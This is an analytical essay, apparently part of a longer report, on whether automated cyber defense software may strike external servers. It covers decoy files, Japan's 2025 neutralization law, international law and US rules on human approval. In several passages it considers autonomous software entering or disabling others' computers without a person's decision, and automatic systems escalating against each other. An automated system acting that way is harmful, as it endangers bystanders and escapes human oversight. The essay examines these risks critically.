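The scope of effects is internal or external, and "external" here includes merely sending information to outsiders. The degree of cooperation depends on whether the owners of the affected network know of the action and consent to it. The four types of effect are sharing information about a threat, collecting more of it, blocking hostile activity, and preemptive action, which disables a source of attacks. A response is automatic if no key step needs a person.

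With these features, the cases form a rough ladder.

| Response | Scope | Cooperation | Type of effect | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from an address | Internal | Own network | Blocking | Usually automatic |
| Lure an intruder to a fake server | Internal | Own network | Collecting | Usually automatic |
| Give attacking addresses to internet providers | External | Cooperative | Sharing | Either |
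| Plant a file that reports where somebody opens it | External | Non-cooperative | Collecting | Automatic once opened |
| Plant spyware in a decoy file | External | Non-cooperative | Collecting | Automatic once opened |
| Tell malware to stop (Coreflood) | External | Non-cooperative, court order | Blocking, preemptive | Planned by people, then automatic |
| Delete an intruder's file (web shells) | External | Non-cooperative, warrant | Preemptive | Directed by people |
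| Patch and restart a computer (Welchia) | External | Non-cooperative | Preemptive | Automatic |
| Disable a remote server | External | Non-cooperative | Preemptive | Either |

Couzigou recounts in *Hacking-Back by Non-State Actors and the Rule of Law* that in 2011 a criminal group called Koobface used Facebook's servers to spread malware, and that Facebook's technicians responded by disabling the group's main control server. The technicians did this themselves, whereas MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would have launched some kind of counterattack automatically.

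The third step is the first to reach beyond the defender's network, but it changes little, because an internet provider that receives a list of attacking addresses can check it, ignore it or warn its customers. A response can still do harm when networks cooperate. In an example from Denning and Strawser, several networks agree to block an address that carries both hostile and legitimate traffic. The block also affects the address's legitimate users, who haven't consented to it.

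The larger change comes at the fourth step, where the defender affects a computer without its owner's consent. It is also hard to tell which responses belong on this step, because the intruder carries the defender's file across the boundary.

### Decoys that run on the intruder's machine

The government of Georgia (the country) used such a file against a hacker who had been stealing documents from its ministries. An antivirus program had flagged the hacker's first file in March 2011, and officials found 300 to 400 infected computers in government agencies. They cleaned the computers and blocked the server that received the stolen documents, but the hacker came back with infected emails disguised as messages from the president's office.

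Officials then deliberately let the hacker infect a computer. They had put spyware on it, inside an archive named as if it contained an agreement between Georgia and NATO. When the hacker copied and opened the archive, the spyware started. It took pictures with the hacker's webcam and searched for documents, one of which contained instructions in Russian on whom to target. Georgia published the pictures in October 2012.

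Denning and Strawser classify this as a mild counterstrike. They argue that the hacker shares the responsibility, since he broke into the computer and chose to steal the file, and that Georgia only spied on him in return and destroyed nothing. That seems fair in this case, where people had followed one intruder for months before they set the trap.

The argument for the Georgian operation would be weaker if applied to software that put spyware into decoy files on every computer in a company. Spyware runs on the computer of whoever opens the file, who may not be the thief. An employee might open one while looking for something else. A thief might publish the stolen files, and a journalist or a security researcher might open one. None of these people would have broken into anything. The Georgian operation harmed only the hacker, but officials couldn't be certain of this until he had opened the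 archive on his own machine.

A beacon does less harm in these situations. It is a file that, when somebody opens it, reports the computer's internet address and sometimes details of its network. If a journalist opens one, the company intrudes by learning an address it had no right to, but the beacon doesn't turn on the journalist's webcam. The address may not be the thief's, because the thief might have opened the file on somebody else's hijacked computer. An investigator can reasonably use the address as a clue, but it is a poor basis for software to choose a target.

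### Where defense turns into offense

Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action* counts measures inside a network as defense, even if they are active. Couzigou also treats measures that occur outside the defender's network as offensive, which makes the Coreflood operation offensive, along with attempts to damage an attacker's computer. But a rule based on location is harder to apply to software that can move between networks. Couzigou lists beacons among the defensive measures, although a beacon runs on whatever computer the stolen file ends up on.

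Denning and Strawser instead classify an action by its purpose. They consider it defensive if it is needed to stop an attack that is under way or about to happen, and if the harm it does is proportionate to the harm it prevents. They consider retaliation for a past attack offensive. On this view, the Coreflood takedown was defensive, although it affected very many other people's computers, because the malware was still stealing passwords and the command to stop it did no other damage. "Defensive" describes the takedown better than "offensive" does, but a defensive action can still be unlawful.

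Under their standard of necessity, a defender who has already blocked a server can justify disabling it only by the damage that blocking would miss. Suppose an attack would do another $1 million of damage. Blocking the server's address prevents 90% of that, and disabling the server prevents half of the remaining $100,000, or $50,000. If the server belongs to a bystander, disabling it costs that bystander $200,000. The expected harm then exceeds the gain whenever the chance that the server belongs to a bystander is above 25%, since 0.25 × $200,000 is $50,000. At Hugging Face, the known machines between the agents and their target all belonged to other people.

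The best argument for disabling the server is that it protects others. If the same server is attacking ten more companies and each would save $50,000, the total gain, including the defender's, is $550,000. That is more than a bystander would lose, even if the server certainly belongs to one. Denning and Strawser would accept some harm to bystanders if it is unintended, temporary and limited to property, and if the owner can get compensation where appropriate. But they add that the action may not be permissible when a defender can't reasonably estimate its effects, because computers also run life support and power grids. Software that has only the server's address can't make that estimate. The strike is also unnecessary if the hosting company will shut the server down when asked, as it often will.

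The four features also leave out attribution and time, which the attack on Hugging Face showed to be important. The table entries for disabling the source's server would be the same on July 11 and July 20, but on July 11 nobody knew whose server it was. By July 20 the better information would have come too late to be useful for a strike, because the attack had been over for a week. *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, a framework from the German policy institute interface, covers attribution and time, as well as collateral consequences.

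Couzigou makes the usual case for automation, that damage grows while people detect, attribute and answer an attack. That argument is sound for detection and for choosing among internal responses, but automating the response doesn't speed up attribution. If software strikes in two seconds and identifying the attacker takes nine days, the software has acted before anyone knows who the attacker is. Denning and Strawser favor automation in many cases, but they would rule it out where it creates too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if the defense is then too slow to work.

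A rule based on location is a practical limit for software that acts by itself, though it may be a crude definition of defense. A company can give the software a list of the company's own computers and accounts and forbid it to change anything else. The software can check that list in milliseconds, which is too little time for it to determine whether a strike is necessary or who owns a distant server.

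## International law and Japan's 2025 law on striking back

A state's software can block foreign traffic all day without breaking international law. An automatic firewall acts on computers in the state's own territory and has no effects in anybody else's, as Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, explains. The law starts to matter when the software changes something on a computer abroad. (For a company that hacks back, the main legal risk is national criminal law, because the international rules bind states.)

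### When a response is unlawful in the first place

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Most governments that have published a view use a cyber operation's "scale and effects" to judge whether it counts as a use of force. Software that wrecked machinery or injured people abroad would probably count, but deleting a file would not.

A second rule prohibits intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Lawyers disagree about how much pressure counts as coercion, but a breach requires an intent to coerce. A state that disables a server only to stop an attack usually has no such intent.

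Most automatic strikes would fall short of force and coerce nobody, so their lawfulness often depends on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. States disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule. The British government regards it as a principle behind the other rules, so that a remote operation breaks the law only if it amounts to force or intervention. France and Iran seem to hold that any unauthorized entry into their systems violates sovereignty. New Zealand accepts the rule but doesn't think every intrusion breaks it.

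Michael Schmitt, an American international lawyer, is the best-known defender of the view that sovereignty is itself a rule of international law. He edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but nonbinding expert account of how international law applies to cyber operations. In an article with Liis Vihul the same year, he argued that states and courts have long treated incursions into another state's territory as unlawful even without the use of force, such as when a military aircraft crosses a border without permission. On this view, the same rule applies to incursions into computers in another state's territory.

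Gary Corn and Robert Taylor disagree. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) summarizes their view that sovereignty is an overarching principle that doesn't by itself prohibit incursions too brief or slight to count as force. They point out that sovereignty has never worked the same way in every domain. For example, states forbid unauthorized flights through their airspace but accept satellites passing overhead.

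A growing number of governments have sided with Schmitt, and the United States has moved away from a 2017 Pentagon memorandum that took something like the British view. But the governments that accept the rule disagree about what violates it. Even the manual's experts couldn't agree on whether deleting data from a foreign computer violates sovereignty if the computer keeps working normally, which is how a careful defender would want to remove malware. A programmer could avoid the disagreement by following the French position everywhere, but then every entry into a foreign computer would need a justification.

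A state can violate another state's sovereignty or the prohibition on force without intending to, so a bug that makes its software damage the wrong server does not excuse the state.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a response to another state's unlawful act that would otherwise be unlawful itself. For example, if one state's intelligence service is disrupting another state's ports, the injured state may disable the service's server to make it stop. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

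The first condition for a countermeasure is that another state has broken an obligation toward the injured state. The attack must be legally attributable to that state, which means it was carried out by the state's own agencies or by people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Software can detect an intrusion in a second, but network traffic rarely shows who employs the intruder. After nine days, Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack to a company, and a company's conduct isn't normally attributed to its government. Even a correct identification in the first second would not by itself have justified a countermeasure against the United States.

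The response must also be directed at the responsible state, so a response based on a mistaken attribution fails this requirement too, even if the mistake was made in good faith. The Commission warns in its commentary that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may itself be the wrongdoer if the assessment is wrong.

Software could do better at meeting the legal limits on a response's purpose and duration. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. Its effects should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end when the wrongful act does. People can settle most of this in advance by allowing the software only reversible actions. The software can then detect within seconds that the attack has stopped and reverse its own actions.

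Proportionality compares the response with the injury. Software can count how many of the defender's machines are down, and for how long. It has much less information about the harm a response would cause, because a server that looks like an attacker's relay may also run a city's bus timetable. The law doesn't require an exact match. In a 1978 dispute between the United States and France over air services, the arbitrators accepted that any judgment of proportionality can only be approximate.

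Finally, the injured state must usually first call on the other state to stop, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The Commission's articles don't require the announcement or the offer for urgent measures, and the British government said in 2018 that it isn't always obliged to give notice before responding to a cyber intrusion. Software could send a warning in a fraction of a second, but if it struck two seconds later, no official would have read the warning and the other state would have had no chance to comply.

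### Necessity

Necessity seems better suited to autonomous defense because it doesn't require another state to have acted unlawfully. A state may break an obligation when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that the breach doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects. A state can therefore invoke necessity even if the attacker is a criminal gang or unknown, and even if the response affects a country that has done nothing wrong.

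The Tallinn Manual 2.0 accepts necessity as a basis for cyber operations in response to sufficiently grave attacks, such as shutting down a large power grid or grounding flights nationwide. The theft of one company's customer records would fall far short of that threshold.

Software can assess some of these elements. People can list the state's essential interests in advance, and sensor readings can show circuit breakers opening across the grid. Those readings would be good evidence of a grave and imminent peril, though a faulty sensor could produce them too.

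Showing that a strike is the *only* way is harder, because it requires ruling out every alternative. According to the Commission's commentary, necessity fails if another lawful method is available, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Software can block the attacking address and see within seconds whether the attack continues, but it can't easily tell whether the hosting company would shut down the server if somebody called. If the damage is only seconds away, though, a phone call is no longer a real alternative, so a fast attack makes this element easier to satisfy, as long as a strike would still arrive in time.

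The interests of the affected state are the hardest element to judge, again because the software doesn't know what the foreign server does.

Critics of a broad reading worry that necessity is easy to abuse, a point Christian Schaller made against the manual in 2017. The International Court of Justice held in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that a state may rely on necessity only exceptionally and is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. Reliance on necessity would be hard to describe as exceptional if a program acted on that basis several times a week. The plea also fails if the state contributed substantially to its predicament, so a government that had left a known flaw in its grid unpatched for a year might lose the argument for that reason alone.

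### Self-defense, and Haataja's doubts

Self-defense can justify even the use of force, but only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves this term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States applies it to any use of force. Britain says a cyber operation would qualify if, for example, it disabled air traffic control and brought down a civilian aircraft. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the defending state must report it to the UN Security Council.

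Haataja uses an imaginary system called Chaos to examine automatic self-defense. Chaos is loosely based on Mayhem, the winner of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, and protects a state's networks. When blocking fails to stop an attack from another state, Chaos traces the source and disrupts the computers there.

Tracing alone would probably be lawful, since few states object to espionage as a breach of sovereignty. Disruption is much harder to justify. Chaos would have to establish that the other state was behind the attack, in fact and in law. To decide whether it was an armed attack, Chaos would have to measure deaths, injuries and physical destruction as well as effects on computers. It would also have to establish that blocking was insufficient and diplomacy unavailable. Haataja thinks people could program some of these thresholds in advance, but not all, because governments decide what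 counts as an armed attack partly on political and strategic grounds.

This objection is stronger than saying that Chaos lacks data. More sensors would help Chaos count offline power stations, but their data would not show whether Chaos's government wanted to treat the outage as grounds for war.

International law also lets a state act before an attack arrives, if the need to act is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This old formula fits machine speed fairly well. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney general, applied anticipatory self-defense to cyberattacks that an enemy could launch in a split second. But Haataja considers it extremely problematic to let software make the decision. Suppose Chaos finds another state's malware in the controls of a dam during a diplomatic crisis. It would have to predict whether that state meant to use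 the malware. A strike would also usually be unnecessary, because Chaos could delete the malware from the dam's own computers.

Haataja concludes that an offensive operation is easier to keep lawful than an automatic defense. Stuxnet's developers knew their target, Iranian uranium centrifuges, and designed the malware to cause damage only there. Lawyers could have assessed its expected effects before its release. People who deploy an automatic defense don't know in advance whose computer it will strike.

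Self-defense, countermeasures and necessity each require several judgments, and the chance of at least one error rises with the number of judgments. Suppose that a strike needs five elements, and that each time the software finds an element present, it has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, it is right about all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly a quarter of its strikes would be unlawful. Haataja accepts that Chaos could act lawfully in principle if it made every judgment correctly. He concentrates on self-defense, the hardest justification for software to meet, and doesn't work through countermeasures or necessity.

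### Margulies on proportionality and speed

Margulies is more worried that victims won't be able to respond quickly. He argues that a very strict reading of proportionality rewards whoever attacks first, since the victim must stop to calculate while the damage spreads. He would give the victim a "margin of appreciation", a term from European human rights law for the leeway a court allows a government. A response could then be lawful even if it slightly exceeded strict proportionality.

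In return, the state would have to take every feasible precaution, either before or after the response if there was no time during it. He groups these precautions into four kinds.

| Precaution | What the state does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maps an adversary's networks, and sets decoys to study intruders | Mostly before an attack |
| Coordination | Relies on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, often with one system watching another | Before and during the response |
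| Repairs | Helps to fix damage the response caused, including in third countries | Afterward |
| Review | Checks regularly how the software has performed in the field | Between attacks |

An advantage of this scheme is that people do most of their work beforehand, as well-prepared missile crews do, because nobody could do it in the few seconds available.

The proposal partly describes what the law should become. Margulies acknowledges that a full duty of precaution in countermeasures and self-defense doesn't exist yet, although he thinks the law is moving that way. For now, precautions serve mainly as evidence that a state took care.

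To map an adversary's networks, a state often has to enter them, which France and Iran would apparently consider a violation of sovereignty in itself. A map of the adversary's own networks is also of little use if the attack comes through a computer in another country that the adversary hijacked the day before. Repairing that computer would not undo the harm caused while it was down, such as a missed medical appointment.

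The margin applies to the scale of a state's response and doesn't excuse striking the wrong state. Margulies therefore offers a plausible way to reconcile speed with proportionality, but his approach doesn't make attribution any faster.

### An attack through a hospital's server

Suppose a foreign intelligence service is sending commands to malware in another state's power grid through a server it has hijacked at a hospital in a third country. The first substations have gone dark, and the rest of the grid may fail within minutes. The victim's software detects commands coming from the hospital's address.

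Blocking the address is an internal response and needs no justification. But suppose the block fails because the hospital's server can also forward commands through a cloud service that the grid operator uses for its own work. The software could then enter the hospital's server and delete the relay program, or shut the whole server down.

Countermeasures justify neither, because the intelligence service's state has committed a wrong but the response would affect the hospital's country, which hasn't. The hospital's country has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, a principle from a 1949 case about naval mines in the Corfu Channel. Some governments doubt that this principle creates a binding duty for cyber operations, and nobody there knew about the hijacking. If the victim told that country's government and it refused to help, a countermeasure might then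 be justified, but that exchange could take hours.

Necessity is a more promising justification, because the loss of a national grid is a grave and imminent peril and the hospital's country doesn't have to be at fault. Deleting one relay program probably wouldn't impair an essential interest of that country. But deletion must also be the only way to protect the grid, which is harder to show. If the operators could cut the grid's connection to the cloud service and run the substations by hand for a day, they would have to do that, however inconvenient. If the malware already has its final instructions, deleting the relay would achieve nothing, so it can't be necessary.

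A shutdown is much harder to justify. A lookup might show within a second that the address belongs to a hospital, but not whether the server runs its public website or its intensive care unit. If it runs the intensive care unit, the victim would be endangering the hospital's patients to protect its own essential interest.

If the blackout kills people, it may well be an armed attack by the intelligence service's state. That could justify force against that state, but the hospital's country has attacked nobody. Some governments accept self-defense on the territory of a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack, while others reject the doctrine. Even governments that accept it would normally have to ask that country to stop the attack first, unless there was no time.

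| Response | Countermeasures | Necessity | Self-defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the server's traffic | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Delete the relay program | No, the hospital's country did nothing wrong | Yes, if nothing else would save the grid | Mostly irrelevant, since deletion is unlikely to be force |
| Shut the server down | No, for the same reason | Doubtful, and no if patients would be in danger | Doubtful, since the hospital's country attacked nobody |

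Deleting the relay might need no justification under the British view of sovereignty, because it involves neither force nor coercion, but under the French view it would be unlawful unless the plea of necessity succeeded.

### Japan's law on neutralizing servers

Japan now has a law for situations much like this one. In May 2025 its parliament passed two acts on what the government calls active cyber defense. The first covers reporting, the use of communications data, and oversight. The second lets the police and the military enter and neutralize computers used for attacks, including computers abroad.

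The government explains its reasons in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室, 2025), a set of slides from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. In 2024 the police traced 99.4% of the attack traffic they observed to foreign addresses. Even attacks that appear to come from inside Japan usually lead abroad once investigators trace them back through the hijacked machines. The office also cites foreign precedents. The United States neutralized a network of infected routers in 2024, and Canada has acted against attackers' overseas servers since 2019 to prevent theft from government networks.

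A neutralization has three steps. Officers first log in to the server remotely, for example through a flaw in its software. A hijacked server should have a way in, unless the attacker has since closed it. Officers then check which programs are installed and running. Finally, they stop or delete the attack program, or change the settings to lock the attacker out. This is closer to the FBI's removal of web shells than to destroying a machine.

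### Who may act and who must approve

*重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, the bill for the second act as published by the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), sets out the police procedure. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary knowledge and skills. A designated officer who finds traffic or files that serve an attack, or appear to, may order the computer's administrator to deal with them or do so directly. The need must be urgent, and serious harm to life, health or property must otherwise be likely.

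| | Computer in Japan | Computer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Designated officers of the national or prefectural police | Designated officers of the National Police Agency only |
| Foreign minister | No consultation required | Consultation before the action |
| Oversight commission, ordinary case | Approves beforehand | Approves beforehand |
| Oversight commission, no time for approval | Learns promptly afterward | Learns promptly afterward |

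If officers have no good reason to believe that a computer is in Japan, they must follow the rules for a computer abroad. This default is sensible because attackers hide where their servers are. Officers must not needlessly disrupt legitimate work. Afterward, they must promptly tell the computer's administrator that they accessed it, unless doing so would hinder efforts to stop the attack or they can't locate the administrator.

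The military has a narrower role. The prime minister can order it to act against highly organized attacks from abroad on important computers, such as those of government bodies and operators of essential infrastructure. The attack must threaten national security, the military's special skills or information must be indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police must request or agree to the military's involvement. Military units then work jointly with the police and need the same consultation and approval. They can also protect their own computers, and those of US forces in Japan if the Americans request it.

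The independent Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Commission approves the neutralizations. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of parliament. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, heads the commission and that it gives the final permission.

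Officers can act without the commission's permission if there is no time to get it. The bill gives the example of a computer that is sending traffic that seriously disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, an important computer. Almost any serious attack in progress on a power company could meet that description, so prior approval may apply mainly to servers that the police find before an attack starts. The commission reviews urgent cases afterward and can recommend that the agency concerned make changes, but by then the officers have entered the server. The commission must also report the numbers of approvals and after-the-fact notices to parliament, which should show how often officers rely on the exception.

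### Japan's choice of necessity

The Japanese government accepts that entering a foreign server may violate sovereignty. The National Cybersecurity Office says Japan would then rely on doctrines such as necessity, the only one its slides explain. Necessity suits a country whose attackers work through hijacked machines, because it doesn't require Japan to identify the attackers or show that the server's country did anything wrong.

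But the police law is easier to satisfy than necessity. An officer may take any step normally necessary to prevent serious harm to one person's property. A state can invoke necessity only to protect an essential interest, and only when there is no other way. If a foreign server were about to wipe the computers of one mid-sized factory, the harm to property might satisfy the police law, but the factory is probably not an essential interest of Japan.

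The foreign minister helps close this gap by checking whether a proposed action is permissible under international law. The bill's urgency exception covers only the commission's approval, so the police must consult the minister before acting on a server abroad, even if an attack is under way.

### In force by late 2026

The commission began work on April 1, 2026, and the neutralization powers took effect on October 1, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). The power to collect communications data, which is meant to help the government detect attacks, doesn't take effect until November 2027. For about a year, then, the police can neutralize servers but will lack one of the law's main tools for finding them. Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026) reports that they can use reports from infrastructure companies and information from foreign governments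 in the meantime. It also reports that the police will handle most cases, and that the military will join in those serious enough to affect national security.

Attacks continued that autumn. In late October the government announced that it wanted to disable the computers behind them (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026). On November 6, ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reported further plans involving AI and "cyber rescue teams". It is unclear whether the police or the military had yet neutralized a server under the new law.

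### What the procedure means for machine speed

The neutralization procedure gives the power to enter a foreign server to a designated officer, who acts under the direction of the head of the National Police Agency. The minister must be consulted about a particular action, and the government may first discuss the case at the National Security Council. Nothing in the procedure suggests that software may choose and enter a server without a person's decision, even in an emergency.

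Suppose, for illustration, that the foreign minister's staff can answer in 30 minutes and the commission in another two hours. An ordinary case would then take 150 minutes and an urgent one 30. At that speed, the urgent procedure could sometimes prevent a theft but would rarely keep an intruder from spreading, because the average criminal does so in 29 minutes. Infrastructure companies would still need automatic internal responses for the first half hour.

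Recorded Future, which sells security services, expects attackers to rely more on short-lived servers spread across many hosting companies. If a relay exists for only ten minutes, it would be gone before even the urgent procedure in this example produced permission to enter it.

The law is better suited to servers that stay in place. If the police found 5,000 hijacked routers waiting for an attacker's command, they could study the malware, test a way to remove it and ask the commission to approve the whole list. Software could then clean the routers within minutes, as the Coreflood servers sent out stop commands automatically once a judge had approved them. It is uncertain whether the commission would approve 5,000 computers at once, because the bill describes the procedure for one attacking computer at a time.

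## Rules and proposals on exempting cyber defense

Japan's law requires a person to approve action by the software against a foreign server. US weapons policy lets a supervised Phalanx fire without that approval, so if defending a network is similar enough to shooting down a missile, perhaps defensive software should also be allowed to act without it. Dorothy Denning compared the two in an essay, *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense* (Denning, 2013), and later developed the comparison with Bradley Strawser.

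Denning and Strawser define active cyber defense as direct action to "destroy, nullify, or reduce the effectiveness of" cyber threats. They adapted the Pentagon's definition of active air and missile defense by replacing "air and missile" with "cyber." They count all other protection, such as encryption and backups, as passive. A firewall that permanently blocks an unused entry point is passive, but it becomes part of an active defense when a detector spots hostile traffic and adds a rule to block that traffic.

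A definition can't show that an action is permissible. Their argument for that goes roughly as follows:

1. A state may shoot down a missile even if the debris puts some civilians at risk, provided that it doesn't intend the harm and the harm is small compared with what it prevents.
2. Blocking hostile traffic or stopping malware does the same job against a cyberattack.
3. It usually puts bystanders at less risk than debris does.
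4. So active cyber defense is permissible on the same terms.
5. Some cyberattacks are too fast for a person to stop, and an automatic response that does no unnecessary harm is better than a manual one that comes too late.
6. So defenders may automate a response when they can foresee its effects and the risk to others is acceptable.

Their example for the first premise is Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Israel mostly uses it against rockets heading for crowded areas, where debris from the interception is likely to do less harm than the rocket would. For the third, they point out that a deleted data packet leaves no debris. For the fifth, they imagine an attack meant to make a power generator explode.

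Denning and Strawser write that exempting every cyber action from human approval would be a mistake, both ethically and strategically. They compare an internal response to hitting a missile after it enters the defender's airspace, and disabling the source of an attack to striking the launcher. Phalanx only shoots at things coming toward its ship, so even if all six steps are right, the comparison with point defense supports automating internal responses but not strikes on distant servers.

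### Where networks differ from the sky

The second premise depends on recognizing the attack. A missile has to fly toward the ship to hit it, and radar can measure its speed and course however the enemy disguises it. An intruder with a stolen password has no such physical signature, and the commands used to steal a database can be the same ones used to back it up.

Defenders have looked for substitutes. Denning and Strawser describe a DARPA program that aimed to check users continuously by how they type, move the mouse and write. Such a system could cut off access when the pattern changed. But an employee with a bandaged hand also types differently, and an intruder's software may not type at all. Some attacks can be identified reliably, such as those that use an exact copy of known malware. The objection is therefore strongest against automatic responses to suspicious behavior, and much weaker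 against deleting a file that matches a known worm.

The third premise, about bystanders, is true of most blocking but weaker when a response reaches equipment that other people share. Denning and Strawser mention an attempt to install surveillance code on a central router of Syria's main internet provider, which may have cut off the country's internet in 2012. That was espionage, but a defender who changed the same router could cause the same outage.

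The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. Iron Dome's debris endangers Israelis, most of whom the system protects, whereas a counterstrike endangers the owner of a hijacked server abroad, who may gain nothing from it. Denning and Strawser would reply that all noncombatants' rights count equally, wherever they live. That reply is good if the server runs a hobbyist's website, but weaker if it runs life support.

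An enemy can also provoke an automatic response. Paul Scharre's report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), quoted in Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2023), calls one version of this "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behavior to trick it into a particular action. Missile defenses have the same weakness, since an enemy can send cheap drones to use up expensive interceptors. But software is usually much easier to provoke, because attackers can practice on it more easily than on a weapon like the Phalanx, which few of them can buy. Anyone who can pay for a subscription to a commercial security product can find out what sets it off, as Marcio Enriquez's test of Microsoft Defender suggests.

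Scharre's report also argues that the danger of an autonomous system depends on how much damage it can do before people regain control. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds, so firing at full rate it runs out of ammunition after 21 seconds. Unless its designers add a limit, software can repeat a mistake on every machine it can reach.

### Two automatic systems reacting to each other

Vignard wrote her paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which first released it in 2017. She worries about "flash conflict", in which automatic systems on two sides trigger each other faster than people can step in. She compares this to stock market flash crashes, in which prices collapse even though each trading program follows its own rules correctly.

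She also cites two booksellers whose pricing programs raised the price of a developmental biology textbook, normally under $40, to more than $23 million. According to Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed the case in 2011, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. Neither program had a rule against absurd prices, so a price starting at $40 would pass $23 million after 56 rounds.

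Two defensive programs could get into the same kind of loop if each struck back slightly harder than the other had struck. At one exchange a second, 56 rounds take less than a minute. The loop occurs only if each side's response affects the other in a way that looks like an attack. If both programs only isolate their own machines and block traffic, they may end up cut off from each other, which could be disruptive, but neither damages the other's computers. Because two states could escalate by accident even if they knew exactly whom they were fighting, there is reason to treat external responses differently apart from the problem of attribution.

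In *Army of None*, Scharre draws the same parallel with financial markets and points out that stock exchanges responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Exchanges can do this because they run the market, but no one has that kind of authority over both sides in a war, so each side has to build limits into its own systems and can't be sure that the enemy has done the same.

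Few writers seem to reject the comparison between cyber defense and weapons altogether, though Vignard comes fairly close. She thinks experts on autonomous weapons and experts on cyber operations should learn from each other, because software is central to both fields. But she opposes merging the international talks on the two, because cyber operations raise questions about the meaning of "territory" and "armed attack" that physical weapons don't.

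### Why the Pentagon's directive leaves out cyber

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so software for defending networks never has to go through the senior review that the point-defense exception waives.

Vignard reports, from people familiar with the drafting, that the Pentagon left out cyber because its special problems would have delayed a policy that the department urgently needed for robots. Scharre, who led the drafting group, says in *Army of None* that including cyber would have brought in many more offices and probably made the whole effort fail. Denning and Strawser guess instead that the Pentagon left out cyber because cyberattacks are so fast. Given the accounts from the drafting, the exclusion is poor evidence that the Pentagon ever judged autonomous cyber defense to be safe.

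Deleting the exclusion might change less than expected, because another clause of the directive exempts autonomous weapons from the senior review if they apply nonlethal, nonkinetic force to equipment, as some kinds of electronic jamming do. Much of cyber defense could fit that description, and the clause doesn't require the attack to be urgent or the defense to be local.

Other US rules cover cyber operations, but they mostly deal with who may act and where. The military's joint doctrine on cyberspace operations, published in 2018, separates "internal defensive measures" on the network a unit defends from "response actions", which are taken outside that network without the owner's permission. Response actions need a properly coordinated military order. This distinction nearly matches the one between internal and external responses.

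A 2012 presidential directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, had a closer equivalent to the point-defense exception. Operations with significant consequences needed the president's approval. If an emergency left no time to get it, a department head could act against an imminent or ongoing attack that ordinary network defense wouldn't be enough to stop. The action had to be nonlethal, limited in scope and duration, and unlikely to have significant consequences. A person still made the decision. The first Trump administration replaced the directive in 2018 with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which reportedly made it easier for the Pentagon to approve operations.

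Private companies have far less freedom outside their own networks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter or damage other people's computers without authorization, with no exception for self-defense. Denning and Strawser quote the Justice Department's advice that victims should not try to access or damage a system that seems to be involved in an attack. A company needs no comparable permission to run automatic defenses on its own network.

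### The 2026 memorandum and the bills in Congress

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. News coverage through late November doesn't seem to mention an updated directive, though the department may have issued one without publicity. The memorandum doesn't mention the exclusion of cyber or the point-defense exception, so the department can keep, change or drop either.

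Two other parts of the memorandum could matter more for network defense. One requires a separate policy on how agencies use AI in national security systems, which would presumably include AI that defends military networks. The other requires all AI in the national security agencies to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and its results and take corrective action as needed. This definition has no time limit, so reconnecting a laptop that software isolated by mistake would seem to count as corrective action.

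The memorandum also aims to stop companies from materially changing an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. If officials applied this to AI security products, a vendor might need permission before releasing an update like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

Congress has started to write its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would write the directive's review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, shut it down and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

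The House committee's version mainly requires the Pentagon to update its directive, and Liang thinks the Senate's framework may not become law. Whether the framework would apply to cyber defense depends on which systems the final text covers. The record of near misses would be especially useful in cyber defense, because a company that wrongly isolates a server for ten minutes has little reason to report it.

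### What the Geneva draft covers

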